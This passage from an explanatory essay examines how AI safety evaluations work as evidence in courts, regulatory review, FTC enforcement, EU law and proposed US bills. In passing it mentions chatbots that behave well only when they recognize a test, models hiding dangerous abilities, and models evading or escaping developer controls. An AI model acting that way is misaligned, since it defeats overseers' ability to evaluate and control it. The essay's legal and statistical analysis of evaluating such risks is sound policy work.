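Even a correct comparison doesn't settle how large a difference has to be to matter. With a million applicants in each group, pass rates of 10.0 and 10.1 percent differ by more than two standard errors, which many courts would call statistically significant. But one group passes 99 percent as often as the other. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a pass rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination by race or sex, but they do not cover age.

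An expert could instead submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the year of graduation. If the software consistently ranked the résumé with the earlier year lower, this would be strong evidence that it used the date. Workday could object that invented résumés do not resemble real ones, or that each employer configures the software differently. The experiment could also miss other clues to age, such as the length of work history.

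Workday could not use its own statistical test for bias as a defense without disclosing which employers, jobs and groups the test covered, and the resulting pass rates.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes some of this easier for claimants. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer is liable for injury from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless.

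A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply with the order, if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

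Another presumption, especially relevant to AI, applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the claimant would have to explain how an AI system works internally. If the claimant then shows that the product was probably defective, the court must presume that it was. The same rule applies to causation, and the manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

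How much the presumption helps a claimant depends on the country. German civil courts normally require the judge to be convinced of a fact, so a claimant gains a great deal if showing that the fact is likely is enough. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the presumption may add little there.

Under these rules, an imperfect evaluation could be enough for a claimant to obtain the chatbot's logs, which an American claimant would request in discovery. If the logs led the court to presume a defect, the developer would need an evaluation strong enough to disprove the defect. It could not simply argue that the chatbot was safe when it first reached the market, because the directive keeps manufacturers responsible for defects caused by updates under their control.

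### The two tests in the chatbot case

In an American court, the two evaluations would do different work on each of the five questions.

| Question | Developer's zero in 520 | Claimant's 14 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the chatbot defective? | Weak, since the test came before the update | Useful once people have checked the flags and the claimant has corrected for the mix of conversations |
| Was a safer design feasible? | Almost no help, because it tested one design | A baseline for running the same conversations with a filter |
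| Did the developer know of the risk? | Shows that this test gave no warning | No help, because the claimant ran it after the injury |
| Did it take reasonable care? | Shows that the developer tested before release | May show what a more realistic test would have found |
| Did the chatbot cause the injury? | Almost no help | Little help without the user's own conversation |

The developer's evaluation is most useful as evidence of what the developer knew and how careful it was, but offering it for those purposes invites questions about every other test the company ran. If an engineer had reported dangerous answers from a smaller test, the evaluation's count of zero dangerous answers would no longer show that the company had received no warning.

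The claimant's result could help to prove negligence if the developer had similar recordings before release and could have replayed them at modest cost, but it cannot show what the developer knew. The claimant would have to show that a careful developer would have run such a test at the time, not only that the test looks sensible after the injury.

The update may give the claimant an even simpler argument. The developer already had the 520 prompts and a program to run them, so testing the new version would have cost very little. A jury could find it careless to release the update without repeating the test, even if nobody else in the industry repeated such tests. To win damages, the claimant would still have to show that repeating the test would probably have revealed the problem. That is doubtful if all 520 prompts were short questions and the user was injured after a long conversation.

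## AI evaluations in regulatory proceedings

A lawsuit over a chatbot usually begins after someone is hurt. A regulator can act earlier, by restricting a product, stopping an advertisement or demanding a report, and may rely on the same kinds of AI evaluation. *Daubert* does not govern what evidence an American agency may use, because the Federal Rules of Evidence apply to courts rather than agencies. Even in a formal hearing, an agency may consider almost any relevant evidence.

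Judges review an agency's decision if someone challenges it. If the agency held a formal hearing, they ask whether it had substantial evidence for its findings, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept them. They also overturn arbitrary decisions, such as those that ignore an important part of the problem or contradict the agency's own evidence. An agency that makes a general rule must usually disclose the data and methods behind it early enough for outsiders to criticize them. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, set out this duty in *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), though some judges have since doubted that it has a basis in the statute on agency procedure.

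The substantial evidence standard can be easy to meet. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert testified that the economy had 360,000 jobs that a former construction worker seeking disability benefits could still do. She relied partly on her own surveys, which she declined to hand over. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that her refusal did not automatically prevent her testimony from counting as substantial evidence. In an ordinary civil lawsuit, the worker would normally have been entitled to the data. By the same reasoning, an agency might rely on an AI evaluator who kept the prompts secret, although the secrecy could still make the evidence less convincing.

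### What judges ask about an agency's model

In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit upheld pollution limits for coal-fired power plants that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had chosen partly with a computer model of the electricity industry. The judges wanted the agency to publish its assumptions and data, consider comments and admit uncertainty, but they did not try to decide whether the model's forecasts were right. They insisted that responsibility for the decision remain with "the agency rather than the computer".

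In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007), the D.C. Circuit struck down two provisions that the federal trucking regulator had justified with a model of driver fatigue. One let drivers spend 11 hours a day at the wheel instead of 10, and the other let them restart their weekly count of hours after 34 hours off. The agency had revealed how it calculated the risk of long driving hours only when it issued the final rule, so critics could not respond in time. It also had not explained why the model left out fatigue that builds up over a week, although the restart let drivers work more hours per week. Within months, the agency reissued both provisions with a fuller explanation.

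In *Columbia Falls Aluminum v. EPA* (1998), the court struck down a waste treatment standard because the laboratory test it relied on had no rational relationship to the reality it was supposed to represent. The EPA required aluminum smelters to treat a toxic waste until little poison leached out in the test, which used an acidic liquid to imitate conditions in a landfill. The actual disposal site was strongly alkaline, and much more arsenic and fluoride leached out there than the test had predicted. The EPA knew this and kept using the test.

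A regulator could make the same mistake with a chatbot if it kept accepting a clean result on 520 prompts after user logs had shown frequent harmful answers. Judges reviewing an agency and judges applying *Daubert* ask similar questions about fit, but they apply different standards. A trial judge must find an expert's method more likely than not reliable, while a judge reviewing an agency mostly checks its reasoning. An agency that loses can often try again with better reasons.

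This review works only if the agency's methods are public. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has a framework for reviewing advanced AI models but had not released it by mid-October 2026. Outsiders did not know which models it covered. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Agencies must disclose their methods when they make rules through public comment, so a government that reviews models without such a rule may avoid that duty. After Anthropic and the government clashed over a model in June, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the country had no clear answer on "what evidence should trigger intervention".

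### Evidence for an advertised accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about a product before making it. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence, without proving the claim false. How much evidence is adequate depends partly on the harm a false claim could cause, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect.

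Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as over 98 percent accurate. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC's official analysis of the settlement, alleges that the underlying model could classify only academic writing accurately, although customers were submitting marketing text. It also alleges that the model's accuracy was about 53 percent on non-academic text written by AI. Workado settled, so no court examined these figures. The FTC approved the final order in August 2025 by three votes to none.

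An FTC official said that the detector "did no better than a coin toss", but the 53 percent figure alone does not establish that, because it covers only text written by AI. If the detector also flagged 53 percent of human writing, a flag would be no evidence that a text was written by AI. If it flagged only 2 percent of human writing, a flag would be quite informative, because it would be about 26 times as probable for AI text as for human text. Either way, the detector missed nearly half of the AI text, so the advertised 98 percent would be badly misleading.

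The order requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about how well such a product works. According to a passage quoted by the news site CyberScoop, the kind of evidence required depends on the expertise of professionals in the relevant area. The wording overlaps with *Daubert* but serves a different purpose.

| | *Daubert* and Rule 702 | The Workado order |
|---|---|---|
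| What needs support | An expert's opinion | A company's claim about its product |
| Amount of evidence | Sufficient facts or data | Sufficient "quantity, quality, and timeliness" |
| Error rate | One factor among several | Central, if the claim is an accuracy figure |
| Opinion of the field | General acceptance is one factor | Professional expertise determines what kind of evidence is appropriate |
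| When the evidence must exist | When the party offers the testimony | When the company first makes the claim and each time it repeats it |

The last requirement suits AI products well, because an update can make an old test irrelevant. If the developer in the invented chatbot case had advertised that its safety tests found no harmful answers, the claim would be literally true of the 520 prompts, but many customers would take it to describe the chatbot they were using. A developer under an order like Workado's would need evidence about the updated version to keep running the advertisement.

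Workado must also keep its evidence and post a description of it with its claims. The order binds only Workado. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring says the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

### The European Union's power to run its own tests

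The FTC usually starts from what a company has said. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model whether or not its developer has advertised anything. The Act requires developers to test general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if those models have systemic risk. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

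The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

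Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A chatbot test has internal validity if its result reflects the chatbot's answers and not, say, a scorer that timed out. It has external validity if the result is a good guide to behavior outside the test. It is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get a similar result. Under the code, evaluators should also try hard to bring out dangerous abilities and consider whether a model might be hiding them. These requirements cover much of what American judges examine as error rate, fit and access, but they apply before anyone has sued.

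*Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, by Afroze, compares the two approaches for a different part of the AI Act, its rules on high-risk systems such as those police use. Courts apply *Daubert* only after one side challenges evidence in a particular case, while the Act requires documentation, logs and human oversight from the start. Afroze proposes that courts presume evidence inadmissible if the system that produced it lacks the required technical documentation. This would give developers a strong reason to write the documentation, and would help defendants who now lose arguments about trade secrets. But complete documentation would not show that a system works on the sample in dispute.

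If a developer challenges a Commission decision based on a complex technical assessment, the EU's courts look for a manifest error rather than repeat the assessment. Since *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, they have also checked that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything relevant, and that it can support the conclusion.

This review can be demanding. The Commission had classified some powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled, partly because rats in one study developed tumors. Those tumors would be weak evidence about people if the dust had simply overwhelmed the rats' lungs, so an expert committee calculated how much space the dust took up, using the density of single particles. But the particles clump together with gaps between them and fill more of the lung than that density implies.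 The EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022 because the committee had not properly taken this into account, and the Court of Justice upheld the result in August 2025. An AI evaluation might fail in the same way if it left out an equally basic fact, such as the filters around the deployed model.

### State laws on safety reports

California and New York require developers to disclose their evaluations but do not approve models in advance. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model (one of those trained with the most computing power). The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, pointed out that leading developers were already publishing system cards voluntarily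 and that the bill would make transparency a legal duty.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

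These laws do not require a model to reach a minimum score, and a test summary may omit the transcripts that outsiders would need to check it. A careless evaluation may also be hard to punish. The FTC can act against an unsupported claim, but California must show that a statement about catastrophic risk was false or misleading, and the developer can reply that it reasonably believed its own test. The laws would also help little in the chatbot case, because one injury from a wrong dose is far below California's catastrophe threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

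### Proving an imminent catastrophe

In October 2026, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

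*Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a bill that would require outside evaluations every 180 days. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, initially for 45 days.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under the bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. This differs sharply from ordinary review of an agency. The judges in *Costle* asked whether the EPA had explained its model, but a judge under this bill would have to be convinced that the danger was real. An evaluator who testified might also have to satisfy Rule 702, in which case the court could apply the *Daubert* factors to the testimony.

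Almost no current evaluation would be enough by itself to show an imminent risk, because evaluations mainly measure what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's test showed that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off could break into a hardened simulated network. Commerce would also need evidence that attackers could get past the safeguards, that someone was likely to try soon, and that a real attack would cause enormous damage. It might estimate a 50 percent chance that attackers would get past the safeguards within 45 days, a 20 percent chance that one of them would then attack a sufficiently valuable target, and a 20 percent chance that the attack would succeed. Multiplying these gives a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. A judge who thought "imminent risk" meant that disaster was probable would refuse to block the model.

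The best evidence would combine facts from outside the laboratory with a test of the deployed version of the model, including its safeguards. Those facts might include logs of users preparing an attack, a stolen copy of the model, or an incident in which the model had already escaped its developer's controls. But by the time such facts emerge, the government might have little time left to prevent the harm.

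The bill puts much of the risk from uncertainty on the public, because an uncertain court would leave the model available. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill requires the court to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of failing to block it. The required finding of catastrophic risk partly addresses that omission, but it determines only whether the court may act, not how a judge should weigh a small chance of thousands of deaths against a few weeks of lost sales.

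Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was broader than the draft. It called for power to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", along with safeguards against misuse of that power. Its four categories of risk included AI-accelerated AI development (Quartz, 2026), which is not among the draft's three grounds for blocking a model. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft did not include everything the company wanted to become law (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also promised to revise the draft's wording on overriding state laws.

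Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of causing catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. This would make evaluations much more consequential. The British test is much stronger evidence that a system can cause harm than that harm is imminent. Many useful systems may be capable of catastrophic harm in the wrong hands, so a shutdown power based on capability alone could be too broad.

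### The validity case

These proposals differ over who must prove what, but give little guidance on how to connect a test with a decision. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose that an institution prepare a "validity case" for each claim it wants to rely on. The institution would have to state the claim exactly, give the evidence and assumptions behind it, explain why they apply to the people and setting in question, and say what would make it stop relying on the claim.

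Their main example is an employer whose software predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. The employer treats a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. Even accurate predictions may not reflect diligence, since people may leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. The employer would have to justify the prediction, the judgment about diligence and the policy of rejection separately, and applicants would not have to prove their diligence.

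The proposal also covers chatbots that give medical advice. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study in which doctors judged 5 to 13 percent of answers from four chatbots unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The researchers chose the 222 questions, so the study does not show how often ordinary users get unsafe answers. In another study, with 1,298 participants, those who used a language model identified medical conditions less accurately than those who used their usual sources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some users left out important information or did not follow the advice. A developer that tested only the chatbot's answers would miss these problems.

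An assessor could reach four conclusions about a claim, each with a different consequence. The examples here apply them to the invented chatbot case.

| Assessor's conclusion | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no clear meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "The chatbot is safe" |
| The claim is clear, but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or do not rely on the claim | "The updated chatbot seldom gives wrong doses", with tests of only the old version |
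| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | The chatbot drafts answers for a pharmacist to check |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend reliance and reconsider past decisions | User logs show many more wrong doses than the tests predicted |

Some claims will remain uncertain however many tests an evaluator runs. Let $o$ stand for everything the evaluator can observe and $z$ for a hidden property, such as whether a chatbot behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Mukundan and colleagues write the combined probability as

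$$p_q(o,z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o)$$

The observations determine $p(o)$, but without further assumptions they do not determine $q$, the probability of the hidden property given those observations. A chatbot that is always careful and one that is careful only in tests could produce identical test results. Running ten times as many of the same prompts would measure $p(o)$ more precisely but would not distinguish the two chatbots. The evaluator would need a different kind of evidence, such as a sample of real conversations.

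A validity case resembles the safety cases that engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe safety cases as claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. They warn that a company using another developer's model may not control when the model changes, so an argument that was sound at release can become outdated without the company noticing.

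The validity case improves on a system card by tying each test to a particular decision. But it sets no general level of accuracy, so two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how consistent assessors would be. They want the required evidence to depend on how serious and reversible an error would be, which raises the question of how much proof a regulator should need before it acts.

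### Precaution and the standard of proof

In a civil trial, the claimant usually wins if its case is more likely true than not. Advocates of precaution argue that a regulator should act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is severe. American courts have accepted this under some statutes. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit let the EPA reduce lead in gasoline without proof that lead from gasoline had already harmed people, because the statute covered emissions that would endanger public health.

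The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let $L$ be the cost of a missed disaster divided by the cost of needlessly blocking a safe model. Blocking the model has the lower expected cost if

$$P(\text{disaster}) > \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If the two errors are equally harmful, $L$ is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent, the same as in a civil trial. If a missed disaster is 100 times as harmful as the other error, the threshold is about 1 percent. The 2 percent chance of catastrophe in the cyberattack example would then justify blocking the model, although it is far below the threshold for a civil verdict.

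Kaur uses the same reasoning to calculate how much testing should precede a release. A regulator who starts with even odds and sets $L$ at 100 needs evidence that favors safety by a factor of 100. If the two possible harm rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 915 independent prompts without a failure would be enough. If they are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the regulator would need 92,097.

Critics of precaution reply that almost any product could cause a disaster in some scenario, and that a regulator can justify nearly any ban by choosing a large enough $L$. Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a new model. And when dangerous models are rare, even a good test produces many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. It would flag 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so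 a flagged model would have about a 16 percent chance of being dangerous. Whether to block it depends on $L$, and no AI evaluation can determine the right value of $L$. Blocking makes sense if $L$ is 100, but not if $L$ is 5, when the threshold is about 17 percent.

The Supreme Court imposed a constraint of this kind in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia. The Court struck down the workplace safety agency's new exposure limit because the agency had cut it from 10 parts per million to 1 without first finding that exposure at the old limit posed a significant risk. But the lead opinion said the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

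Precaution can therefore justify acting on a lower probability of harm, but not on a test that safe and dangerous models fail equally often. The case for precaution is strongest when a test does distinguish them and the regulator can easily reverse its decision. A 45-day suspension is a much smaller burden than a permanent ban, so $L$ is larger and the threshold is lower. The Anthropic draft requires proof of an imminent catastrophe even for the first 45 days, when further tests could still resolve some of the doubt.
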